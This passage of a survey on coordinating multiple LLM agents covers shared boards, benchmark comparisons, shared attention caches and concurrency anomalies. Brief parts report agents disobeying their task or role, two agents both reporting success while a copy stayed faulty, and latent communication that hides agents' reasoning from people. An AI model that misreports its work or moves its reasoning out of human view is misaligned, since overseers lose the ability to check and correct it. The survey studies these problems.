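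In DeLM, no agent can edit or delete an entry. An agent that finds a defect in a peer's code posts a FAIL describing when the defect occurs, and the repair is posted as a new entry with new files. The FAIL stays open until someone resolves it, and before submitting, each agent must resolve any open FAILs that affect its solution. Nothing checks an entry before it appears on the board, whereas PatchBoard's kernel tests every edit. DeLM's instructions also forbid agents from creating separate testing or reviewing tasks. Each agent bases its own checks on the original assignment and reuses its peers' test results where they apply.

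Agents divide the work through the task queue. The first agent reserves a part for itself and posts other parts for its peers. Any agent can then add tasks or claim open ones. The first claim on a task wins, and an agent can hold only one unfinished claim at a time. The queue shows who owns each task and whether it is open, claimed or done. DeLM tracks whether each agent is starting, running or finished, so agents don't have to report this. If an agent stops before it completes a task, its claim remains, but any peer that needs the result can build it in its own workspace. An agent that depends on a running peer looks for other useful work before waiting, and each wait lasts at most 25 seconds.

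### Two agents and the same five parameters

In one test task, agents had to design an optical device that performs as well as possible. They could change the shape and position of its ports, where light enters and leaves, and the pattern of material inside it. In a run with four agents, Agents 1 and 3 independently began to tune the ports. Agent 3 posted an entry listing the five parameters it was going to adjust. Agent 1 saw this entry while importing one of Agent 3's files, because DeLM's responses to commands include a current view of the board. Agent 1 then stopped tuning the ports and went back to refining the material pattern, while Agent 3 continued.

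The exclusive claims hadn't prevented this overlap because they only stop two agents from taking the same item in the queue, and two items with different titles can cover the same work. The agents avoided the duplication because one had described its plans in enough detail for the other to recognise the overlap. Under a lead agent, neither subagent would normally have seen the other's plan, and the lead might not have noticed the overlap until both had reported.

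Agents also save time by sharing unfinished work. In another task, they had to match records that referred to the same customer and then group the customers into households. Agent 1 shared its matching program as soon as the program ran, before tuning the settings. Agent 2 could then develop the household step on real matches while Agent 1 was still improving them.

### Accuracy, time and cost

Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work through a command line, and ten from DeepSWE v1.1, where they change large existing programs. They ran each system three times with GPT-6 Astra and three times with Claude Opus 5.5. They compared DeLM with a single agent in Codex or Claude Code, the same harnesses with instructions to use subagents, and AOrchestra, a research system in which a lead agent creates specialised workers as needed. The table gives accuracy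 in per cent and its standard deviation over three runs, average time in minutes, and cost per task in dollars.

| System | Terminal-Bench accuracy | Time | Cost | DeepSWE accuracy | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | | | | | | |
| Codex | 71.7 ± 11.6 | 26.9 | 9.01 | 88.3 ± 2.9 | 16.6 | 9.40 |
| Codex with subagents | 71.7 ± 11.7 | 20.0 | 25.80 | 90.0 ± 0.0 | 15.8 | 24.97 |
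| AOrchestra | 70.0 ± 5.0 | 25.8 | 11.94 | 83.3 ± 7.6 | 18.3 | 10.74 |
| DeLM, two agents | 85.0 ± 13.2 | 17.5 | 13.65 | 98.3 ± 2.9 | 13.3 | 16.83 |
| DeLM, four agents | 81.7 ± 12.3 | 13.2 | 23.90 | 90.0 ± 10.0 | 12.4 | 30.87 |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | | | | | | |
| Claude Code | 81.7 ± 2.9 | 130.8 | 20.31 | 71.7 ± 2.9 | 49.6 | 12.01 |
| Claude Code with subagents | 80.0 ± 5.0 | 138.6 | 30.88 | 50.0 ± 10.0 | 57.5 | 19.83 |
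| AOrchestra | 76.7 ± 5.8 | 157.2 | 24.22 | 73.3 ± 5.8 | 47.3 | 12.11 |
| DeLM, two agents | 93.3 ± 3.3 | 64.8 | 17.91 | 88.3 ± 2.9 | 33.0 | 12.15 |
| DeLM, four agents | 89.2 ± 5.2 | 52.5 | 29.98 | 90.8 ± 8.8 | 31.6 | 24.49 |

With two agents, DeLM was faster than every rival in all four settings, and its accuracy was 8 to 15 points higher than that of the most accurate rival. It cost about as much per task as one agent in Claude Code, or slightly less, but 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as one agent in Codex. Mao and colleagues also divide the cost by the number of agents, because each agent submits a solution. DeLM is cheaper in all four settings on that measure, but a user who needs only one finished program still pays for all the agents.

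The results have several weaknesses. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and a single system's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 13 points. Mao and colleagues chose tasks that took Codex with GPT-6 Astra a long time (15 minutes to an hour on Terminal-Bench, at least 10 minutes on DeepSWE), since agents have little to gain from coordinating on short tasks. The average times listed for the chosen tasks are identical to Codex's times in the results, so the same runs may have been used for both. If so, some tasks may have been chosen because Codex happened to be slow in those runs, which would slightly exaggerate DeLM's speed advantage with that model.

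One comparison also depended on a harness setting. Claude Code with subagents solved half of the DeepSWE tasks, well below Claude Code alone. Most of its failed runs ended with no changes submitted or with a timeout. The lead agent had often held back the final version while waiting for subagents, which Claude Code shuts down after 600 seconds of continuous idle waiting. A longer limit might have let some of those runs succeed.

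The systems also received different instructions. DeLM's prompt runs to several pages and includes general engineering advice, such as deriving checks from the original assignment and never submitting with a known failure. The subagent versions of Codex and Claude Code got one additional sentence telling them to use their subagents. Some of DeLM's accuracy may therefore come from the advice rather than the board.

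Beyond these twenty tasks, Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, using the lighter model Gemini 3 Flash. Two DeLM agents repaired 63.7 per cent of the faults and four repaired 66.1 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent for AOrchestra. On ProgramBench, agents had two hours to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation. Four DeLM agents passed 53 and 50 per cent of the hidden tests on the two programs tried, while one Claude Code agent passed 34 and 30 per cent. Because the limit was on time, the four agents could use far more computation in total than the single agent.

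### Removing one mechanism at a time

Mao and colleagues tested which parts of the design matter by removing one mechanism at a time from the two-agent version and rerunning the Terminal-Bench tasks. In the table, 1.00 is the speed of a single agent in the same harness.

| Version of DeLM | Speed with GPT-6 Astra | Speed with Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Agents share results only when a subtask is finished | 0.98 | 0.93 |
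| Agents can't see who owns a task or who is still running | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Direct messages replace the shared context | 1.09 | 1.03 |

When any one of these mechanisms was removed, two agents were about as fast as one. They slowed down most when they couldn't see each other's status, because they tended to duplicate work and notice late. Direct messages kept slightly more of the speed, but with GPT-6 Astra they caused the largest loss of accuracy, 3.0 points. Mao and colleagues attribute this loss to the lack of a lasting record that agents can return to and correct, which is close to Corkill's argument for a board that keeps its entries.

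This is good evidence that the speed comes from coordination, but it doesn't explain the accuracy. Removing any one mechanism lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 points, or two of the 60 solutions that two agents submit over ten tasks and three runs. The complete system led a single agent by 13.3 points with GPT-6 Astra and 11.7 with Claude Opus 5.5, so most of that lead remained after each removal. The remaining mechanisms may have made up for the missing one, or the instructions may account for much of the lead.

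### More agents

Four agents were always faster than two in these tests, but less accurate in three of the four settings. With GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, accuracy fell from 98.3 per cent with two agents to 90.0 per cent with four, which only equalled Codex with subagents. This is probably because each of four agents builds less of its solution itself and copies more from its peers. The copied parts may not fit together, and a defect in one of them can end up in several submissions. Across 720 agent runs, agents copied shared files 5,237 times, and in 80 per cent of the runs an agent later fetched a revised version of a file it already had. Repairs can therefore spread through copying too, if somebody finds the defect before the agents submit.

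Reading the board also takes up a larger share of the total cost as agents join. With Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench, the share rose from 1.9 per cent with two agents to 3.7 per cent with four. With GPT-6 Astra, it rose from 9.2 to 17.7 per cent. The board stayed short, averaging under 15,000 tokens by the end of a task. Mao and colleagues tested no more than four agents, but if the share kept doubling each time the number of agents did, reading would take up about a third of the cost with eight agents on GPT-6 Astra.

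A less structured version of the same idea has failed with larger groups. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, gave its agents equal status and had them coordinate through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, and a lock prevented two agents from taking the same task. Some agents held locks for too long or failed to release them. Cursor's post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that even when the locks worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. DeLM avoids part of this problem because each agent has its own copy of the project and an unreleased claim doesn't prevent other agents from doing the work. It is unknown whether that would be enough for twenty agents.

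Short written entries suit some kinds of work better than others. Mao and colleagues compared DeLM with Recursive Language Models (RLM), a method in which a model writes code to search and process a long text. With both using GPT-5, DeLM answered 57.9 per cent of questions that draw on several documents correctly, and RLM answered 55.8 per cent. On OOLONG, a benchmark that requires exact counting and filtering over many records, DeLM scored 53.3 and RLM scored 56.0. A system that combined the two, using code for the counting and a shared context for the findings, scored 60.3 on the multi-document questions and 64.0 on OOLONG.

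### Sharing an attention cache

Agents can also share memory below the level of text. When a language model reads a token, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the layer computes a third list, the query, compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of their values:

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d).

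Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the length of a key. The more closely a key matches the query, the more its value contributes. The software stores all the keys and values in an attention cache, or KV cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The model's next token depends on the earlier text only through this cache, and *Agent Primitives* (2026) relies on this. If two agents run on the same model, one can therefore take over the other's cache without rereading the text behind it.

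*Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025) runs several copies of one model at the same time, without a controller or task queue. Each copy, or worker, writes to its own block of a shared cache and reads all the other blocks, so it can use the other workers' tokens as soon as they are generated. Rodionov and colleagues compare this to several people editing one online document. The workers are prompted to decide for themselves how to collaborate, and the models needed no extra training.

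The main technical difficulty is that a cached key also encodes the token's position in the text, and a block may need to appear at different positions for different workers. Many models encode position by rotating keys and queries through an angle that grows with it. If Rₘ is the rotation for position m, the match between a query at position m and a key at position n is

(Rₘq)·(Rₙk) = q·(Rₙ₋ₘk),

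which depends only on the distance between them. Suppose a worker needs to see another's block 3,000 positions further along than where the cache stored it. The software could rotate every key in the block forward by 3,000 positions, but it gets the same result if it rotates the worker's one query back by 3,000. Hogwild! leaves the stored keys alone and rotates the query once for each block, which takes far less work when a block holds thousands of tokens.

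On one graphics processor, a model with 32 billion parameters took 417 seconds to write a total of 8,192 tokens with one worker, 228 seconds with two and 121 seconds with four. On 817 difficult mathematics problems, workers with a shared cache solved more than a single copy that had the same number of consecutive steps. Two copies that worked separately, after which the model read both solutions, also did better than a single copy, but by a smaller margin. The benefit is mostly speed, since a single copy allowed 16,384 tokens solved 89.65 per cent of the 512 problems it tried. The smallest models strayed from the task when they had access to another worker's text, those with 1.7 billion parameters more than those with 4 billion.

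Rodionov and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate how well pairs of workers collaborated. It rated pairs higher when they saw each other's text token by token than when they saw only finished paragraphs. This resembles DeLM's gain from early sharing, though a model's rating of collaboration is weaker evidence than a measured change in speed.

### Passing internal states from one agent to the next

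Most other systems of this kind let agents work in sequence. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, sorts them by what one agent passes to another: the numerical codes for words, the model's intermediate states, or the whole cache. LatentMAS, the system later work has examined most closely, places the first agent's cache in front of the second agent's at every layer. Its agents can also reason by feeding their internal states back into the model instead of producing words, so parts of the cache don't correspond to any text.

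The agents usually have to run on the same or closely related models. *KVComm* (2025), for example, covers only copies of one model or versions fine-tuned from the same base. A trained adapter can translate between different models, but adapters may be large. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) reduced one from 956 to 13 megabytes. In early experiments where the two models had different contexts, their method was 8.5 times as fast as communicating through text. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reduces the amount sent by passing only one layer's cache.

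Developers have taken better benchmark scores as a sign that agents use the thoughts they receive in this way. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested that assumption by giving agents the wrong cache. In the first experiment, the sender's prompt paired each of four invented names with an invented signal word. The receiver's prompt contained only a question asking which of the four names went with a particular signal word. With the correct cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a sender that had been given irrelevant pairs, it scored 23 to 25 per cent, about chance. With the cache from another question, about 64 per cent of its answers matched the answer to that other question, which shows that the receiver used the cache even when the contents misled it.

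The result was different on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver can see the whole question and could answer it alone. On school mathematics and science questions, swapping caches between questions changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points, the average gain over text reported for LatentMAS. On a set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with the cache from a different question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver apparently benefited from having a normal cache in front of its own, whichever question it came from.

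Passing a cache can help when the sender has information the receiver lacks, but a higher score on a standard benchmark doesn't show that any such information was passed. Not every method passes it reliably. When Cheng and colleagues ran the test with private information on two other systems, KVComm transferred part of the content, and Cache-to-Cache, which uses a trained adapter, transferred none that they could detect.

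### What people can no longer read

People can read a text board and trace an error to the entry that caused it. In the Lisbon example, the user could see that the calendar agent had posted the wrong return date and correct it before the booking agent paid for a flight. If the calendar agent passed on its cache instead, she would see only a very large set of numbers. Deleting the numbers for the mistaken sentence wouldn't reliably remove the mistake, because the model would already have used that sentence to compute the keys and values of everything after it. The cache could also disclose more than she intended, because the booking agent needs only two dates and the full cache reflects every diary entry the calendar agent has read.

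How much of the agents' work people can still read depends on the system. Hogwild! workers write ordinary text that anyone can read, although it may be hard to tell which half-finished sentence influenced another worker. When agents reason in internal states and pass those on, as in LatentMAS, that part of the work produces no text.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points to hybrid designs, in which agents exchange some text alongside their internal states so that people keep more control. *KVMARK* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of how a receiver can tell whether someone altered a cache in transit. It adds a fragile watermark, a hidden pattern that should break if the cache is changed. The watermark can reveal tampering, but it can't help a person understand what the cache contains or notice that the sender was wrong.

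## Does a shared board beat a single agent or direct messages?

With GPT-6 Astra, two DeLM agents solved more programming tasks than one agent in Codex, but they cost more. Some of the gain may have come from the extra spending, because several attempts at a problem are more likely to solve it than one, even if the agents never communicate. For a fair comparison, the group and the single agent need the same model, tools, information and total budget.

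### How extra spending can look like teamwork

Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions right. A developer puts five copies of it on a board, and the group gets 68 per cent right, so the board seems to have added eight points. But if the five copies had worked separately and voted, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least three were right would have been

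10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The whole gain would come from asking five times. In practice, voting usually gains less than this, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

The same thing happened in *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026). The lead agent in their system leaves the solving to workers and tells them which approaches to try and which answers to compare. On 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, the system raised the score of Google's Gemma 4 from 42.7 to 60.7 per cent, at about fifteen times the cost. With the same budget and no lead, Gemma 4 also scored 60.7 per cent when it wrote several separate answers and then used one more call to read them all and write a new one. A majority vote at the same cost scored only 44.7 per cent, so the score without a lead depends on how the budget is spent.

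The comparison also depends on which tokens are counted. Agents on a board may read far more than they write, as they did in LbMAS. A limit that counts only written tokens then leaves out most of the tokens they use, which favours the board.

### When one agent can see everything

If one agent could read all the material, dividing it among several can only lose information, according to Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write from C. Then

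I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M) and Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another and Pₑ is the lowest error rate anyone could achieve. To see why, suppose a reader of the messages has a good method for finding the answer. An agent that holds C could write the same messages, apply the same method and do equally well. The argument also covers a board whose entries all come from C. But it assumes that the agent makes full use of what it reads, and language models often overlook things in long texts.

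Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require linking several facts, using four models released in 2025. The agents had no board or tools and communicated only by messages. Each system had the same limit on reasoning tokens, not counting prompts and final answers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the single agent and two of the multi-agent designs. In one, workers solve the steps of the question in order. In the other, two agents answer and criticise each other's answers, then a third call produces the final answer.

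| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single agent | Workers in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, no system had room for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the best average, though at 10,000 it led debate by only 0.6 points. The single agent tended to stop well short of the limit. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the workers in sequence produced about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent but did worse.

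On 1,175 questions with that model, the single agent correctly answered 124 that the workers got wrong, and the workers correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The workers considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates. This sometimes led them to an answer the single agent had missed, but it also drew them away from the question. In 23 cases, the right answer appeared in their reasoning but not in their final answer.

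Tran and Kiela then replaced some of the tokens that the agents read with random ones. The single agent was still ahead with 30 per cent of the tokens replaced, but at 70 per cent the workers in sequence were clearly better, perhaps because working in steps helped them filter out the random tokens. When Tran and Kiela added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to what an agent meets in a long search, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

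### When the work needs tools

Agents with tools can divide up the searching as well as the reasoning. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six benchmarks. They used up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. In the first kind of group, a lead directed the workers. In the second, all the agents messaged each other, and the third combined these two designs. In the fourth, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. The table gives the single agent's average success in per cent and the relative change with two of the group designs.

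| Benchmark | Single agent | Lead and workers | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | +0.2% | −35% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4 | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52.2 | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | −1.2% | −11% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8 | −50.3% | −70.0% |

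The average change across all designs and benchmarks was −0.3 per cent. The large gain in finance came from work that divides easily. One worker could read the news, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on its operations, while a single agent did these tasks in sequence and covered less. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials and crafted it in three turns. A lead gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three workers, although only the crafting needed a worker. Groups whose members all messaged each other did better on web research (+9.2 per cent) and office tasks (+5.6 per cent), but they also lost 41.5 per cent on PlanCraft.

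Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that predicts when a group will help. In their fitted model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P,

where P is the single agent's score on a standardised scale. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 per cent. Above that, more agents should do harm. The rule fits 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

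The exact threshold is very uncertain, however. The 95 per cent interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be far from 45. The other coefficient is no longer statistically reliable once the analysis accounts for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The averages also include exceptions on both sides of the threshold. The lead and its workers did badly on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent succeeds only 34 per cent of the time, while agents that messaged each other gained on WorkBench, where a single agent succeeds 63 per cent of the time.

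It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues describe them as matched by number of iterations in one place and by reasoning tokens in another, but also report that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. If the groups did use more tokens, their losses are stronger evidence against them and the gain in finance is less certain.

None of these groups had a board. Kim and colleagues considered blackboards hard to apply to language models because classical ones needed structured messages, but agents in LbMAS post ordinary text.

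### When each agent knows something different

Sometimes no agent starts with all the facts. In the Lisbon example, one agent has the diary and another has the budget. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, which tests whether agents pool such facts. Its 65 tasks follow a social psychology experiment in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong choice, and only the facts that individual members hold reveal the right one.

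In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that West City and East Town have supplies or shelter and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two hold facts about a supply truck that was heading for the tunnel to East Town and a fire blocking it. Together these facts rule out both towns and leave North Hill, which people can still reach by road. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

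Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly in 30.1 per cent of cases after discussion, whereas a single agent with all the facts did so in 80.7 per cent. The agents talked in rounds and had no shared store. Human groups had the same difficulty on three of the tasks, though less severely. They chose correctly in 38.5 per cent of cases after discussion, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts. For GPT-4.1 agents, the figures were 23.3 per cent after discussion and 73.3 per cent with all the facts. A meta-analysis that *Consilience* (2026) cites found that human groups spend more of their discussion on what everyone already knows than on what only one member knows.

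Li and colleagues then tested whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them. On 18 tasks, they attached everything each agent knew to its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2, so the agents could combine the facts once they saw them. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion after each round raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 24.1 per cent, because a summary can't contain a fact that nobody has mentioned. Agents told to share everything reached only 46.7 per cent on three tasks.

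A short routine did much better. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up the best evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 scored 80.0 per cent on the 18 tasks this way. The problem was worse in larger groups. Discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three but only 0.6 points in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks.

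HiddenBench shows how much worse a group can do when its agents have to decide which facts are worth mentioning. Agents that share a board still have to make that decision. The results don't show that one agent is better than several at the same job, because the single agent started with all the facts and each group member had only some of them.

### A board with an equal budget

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, used HiddenBench to test groups that did have a shared store. They count the tokens a group writes and work out how many separate agents would have written as many. The group then has to beat one of those agents, their majority vote and finally their pass@n, the chance that at least one of n separate agents is right:

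T(n) = 1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ],

where p is one agent's chance of answering a given question correctly and E is the average over questions. In the earlier example, with p = 0.6 and five copies, pass@n is 99 per cent. No vote or judge that picks among the separate answers can do better, so a group that beats pass@n must have gained something from interaction.

Four copies of Qwen3.8-27B each held some of the decisive facts. The table gives accuracy and pass@n in per cent. A hint means the harness told the agents that their facts differed.

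| What the agents shared | Accuracy | Budget in separate agents | Their pass@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a board | 36.9 | 8.6 | 70.0 |
| Two rounds of debate | 68.8 | 8.8 | 70.3 |
| Three rounds of debate, with a hint | 84.1 | 11.1 | 73.2 |
| A record of everyone's facts, with comments | 88.1 | 7.9 | 69.1 |
| Only their own facts, forwarded | 95.9 | 6.2 | 64.9 |

The ordinary board did worst. He and colleagues explain that agents wrote conclusions based on the few facts they had, and readers adopted those conclusions without learning the facts behind them. The record in the fourth row was also a shared store, but it did well because it contained everyone's facts. Even there, a persuasive comment could mislead an agent that had all the facts.

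Pass@n is easier to beat here than it sounds, because each separate agent lacks most of the facts. A single agent with all the facts and the same budget is a better baseline for deciding whether to divide the work. It scored 94.2 per cent, only 1.7 points below the agents that forwarded facts. The budget also does not count what agents read.

When every agent saw the whole question, the board did not reliably improve accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the advanced science questions that gave LbMAS its largest gain, four agents on a board scored 90.9 per cent and did not reliably beat one agent. He and colleagues also rebuilt DeLM with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and it never beat a majority vote at the same cost on six benchmarks. This casts some doubt on DeLM's accuracy gains, though a small model may use a board less well, and the test did not measure DeLM's main advantage, speed.

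The clearest gain came on DocSweep, where the answer is scattered over more documents than one agent can read. Three agents that divided the documents, with a fourth combining their findings, scored 93.0 per cent, compared with a pass@n of about 17 for separate agents. Agents left to organise themselves opened many of the same documents and scored 20.0, but they scored 86.1 with a prompt that the model had written to assign the reading.

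Agents on HiddenBench also used many tokens to organise themselves. In one experiment, each agent had the right to read one message and could transfer that right to another agent. In about a third of runs, one agent collected enough rights to read everything and answer for the group. Allowing transfers raised accuracy from 49.6 to 67.7 per cent, but the group used as many tokens as 21 separate agents, about two thirds of them on waiting and negotiation. A group whose designers chose the reader in advance scored 86.3 per cent with about half the tokens.

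Few experiments change only the way agents communicate. In Salemi and colleagues' tests, a board did slightly better than a lead agent that called its workers by name, but it cost more. When Mao and colleagues replaced DeLM's board with direct messages, DeLM lost most of its speed advantage but little of its accuracy. The case for a board over messages therefore rests more on speed and on finding the agent that has the information than on better answers for the same money.

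### Where groups go wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in runs of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types, a scheme called MAST. The frameworks failed between 41 and 87 per cent of the time, according to *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026). Agent Communications Vault's summary of an early version of the study, which has the same title, attributes 37 per cent of the failures to misalignment between agents and 42 per cent to specification problems, such as agents disobeying the task or their role.

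A board would not prevent most of the failures classed as misalignment between agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the MAST types to its own agents' runs and reports 32.3 per cent for this group. The largest part, 13.2 points, comes from agents acting against their own reasoning, which can also happen to an agent working alone. Withheld information accounts for 0.8 points and ignored input for 1.9. These figures may understate the problem HiddenBench revealed, because an annotator can easily miss a fact that an agent never mentioned.

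Newer models have improved single agents more reliably than groups. When Tran and Kiela ran several generations of Gemini without a token limit, the single agent and the workers in sequence both improved, but the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. On HiddenBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1 per cent in a group, while versions of GPT-5 did little better than the older, smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Training models on group work may help groups more. In a study by He and colleagues, a group of Qwen3.5-9B agents was trained on its own successful discussions. Over five generations, each trained from the one before, its accuracy on similar tasks rose from 50.9 to 88.6 per cent.

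### Cognition and Anthropic

In 2025 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published an essay called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Cognition argued that every action rests on decisions the agent doesn't state, so workers that can't see each other's work will make conflicting decisions. For example, one might book a flight that lands in Lisbon at midnight while another books a hotel whose reception closes at ten. Cognition recommended using a single agent that sees the whole history.

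In the same year, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends out several workers to search in parallel. It reported large gains over a single agent, but also heavy token use. Tran and Kiela cite this account as evidence that much of the advantage of such systems comes from extra computation.

The two companies were mostly describing different work. Web searches rarely interfere with each other, whereas two changes to one program often do. Mao and colleagues' later tests support Cognition's warning about workers that can't see each other's work. On DeepSWE, Claude Code did worse with subagents than alone, while two DeLM agents, which could read each other's findings and plans, did better than Claude Code in either setup. Cognition's objection therefore seems to apply more to isolated workers than to agents that share a board.

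### Which tasks gain from several agents

A group is most likely to help when there is more material than one agent can read, as in DocSweep. The work should also divide into independent parts, like the news and the filings in the finance tasks. When each step depends on the result of the last, as in PlanCraft, more agents mainly add messages. Groups also have less to gain when a single agent already does well, although 45 per cent is only a rough threshold. Kim and colleagues found signs that coordination overhead does more harm on tasks with many tools, but their office tasks, which had the most tools, were also among the few where groups improved results.

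When agents start with different facts, a board can help if they post those facts and not just their conclusions. When time matters more than money, DeLM's results support using a board even if a single agent could eventually do as well.

The trip to Lisbon has few of these features. A diary, a budget and a list of flights fit easily in one context window, and the choice of hotel depends on the dates and the flight. A single agent with access to all three would probably plan the trip just as well for less. The user might still prefer separate agents so that the one that can spend her money never sees her whole diary.

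## What goes wrong when agents write at the same time?

Hearsay-II and LbMAS run one agent at a time, so nothing on the board changes while an agent is working from it. Agents that run in parallel don't have this protection. Suppose the user with the three travel agents plans a second trip, and the agents' shared memory lists the date as 14 June. The booking agent reads the date and spends half a minute writing a reservation request. Meanwhile, the user tells the calendar agent to move the trip to 21 June, and it updates the entry. The booking agent then submits its request for a flight on 14 June, and the flight is booked for the wrong date.

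This is a stale read, in which an agent acts on a value that another agent has changed since the first agent read it. Khan (2026) uses a similar example in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* and points out that no part of the system has malfunctioned.

A lost update is a write that silently disappears because another agent overwrites it. Suppose the shared memory also holds a to-do list that so far contains only the flight. The calendar agent and the budget agent both read it. The calendar agent adds "ask for leave" and saves the list. The budget agent then adds "buy insurance" to the copy it read earlier and saves that. The list now contains the flight and the insurance, and neither the user nor the agents get a warning that "ask for leave" is gone.

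Agents can interfere with each other even when they never write to the same entry. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a case on a live cluster, a group of machines that runs many services. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version. Agent A had to find and repair them, and Agent B had to make a test copy of one of them. Agent A listed the services before the copy existed. Agent B read the bad version at 4.5 seconds and created the copy at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds, Agent A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the bad version and would have received real traffic at the next release.

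If the agents had worked one after the other, the copy would have ended up sound in either order. Agent B would have copied a repaired service, or Agent A would have found the bad copy and repaired it too. Database engineers call a system serializable if running jobs at the same time always gives a result that could have come from running them one at a time in some order.

### Why slow generation matters

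Databases have handled such conflicts for decades, but their operations usually finish in milliseconds or less. A language model may take seconds or minutes between reading an entry and acting on it. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that other agents change an entry at random, at an average rate *r*. The chance that it has changed by time *T* after an agent reads it is

P = 1 − exp(−rT).

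With one change every 300 seconds, the chance is about 9.5 per cent for an agent that takes 30 seconds. For a database transaction that takes 10 milliseconds, it is 0.003 per cent, or one in 30,000.

Agents also tend to read widely. Lyu and colleagues note that agents search entire code collections and fetch the surrounding context. If the booking agent reads ten entries that each change at the same rate, the chance that at least one changes during its half minute is 1 − exp(−1), or 63 per cent. Many of these changes won't affect the booking, but a system that only compares versions can't distinguish them from the ones that do.

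### Khan's four anomalies

Khan divides each operation into a read, a period of generation and a write, and defines four anomalies that can result. The one in the flight example is called stale generation. It occurs when agent *i* reads an entry at time rᵢ, another agent *j* writes a different value to it at time wⱼ, and agent *i* then writes its own result at time wᵢ, with

rᵢ < wⱼ < wᵢ.

He arranges the anomalies into five levels of protection, where each level also includes the protection of the levels below it.

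| Level | Anomaly it newly prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | |
| L1 | Stale generation: an agent writes a result based on a value that another agent has since changed | The flight is for 14 June, although the trip has moved |
| L2 | Causal cascade: a result survives after the system withdraws the work it relied on | The airport taxi remains booked after the flight is cancelled |
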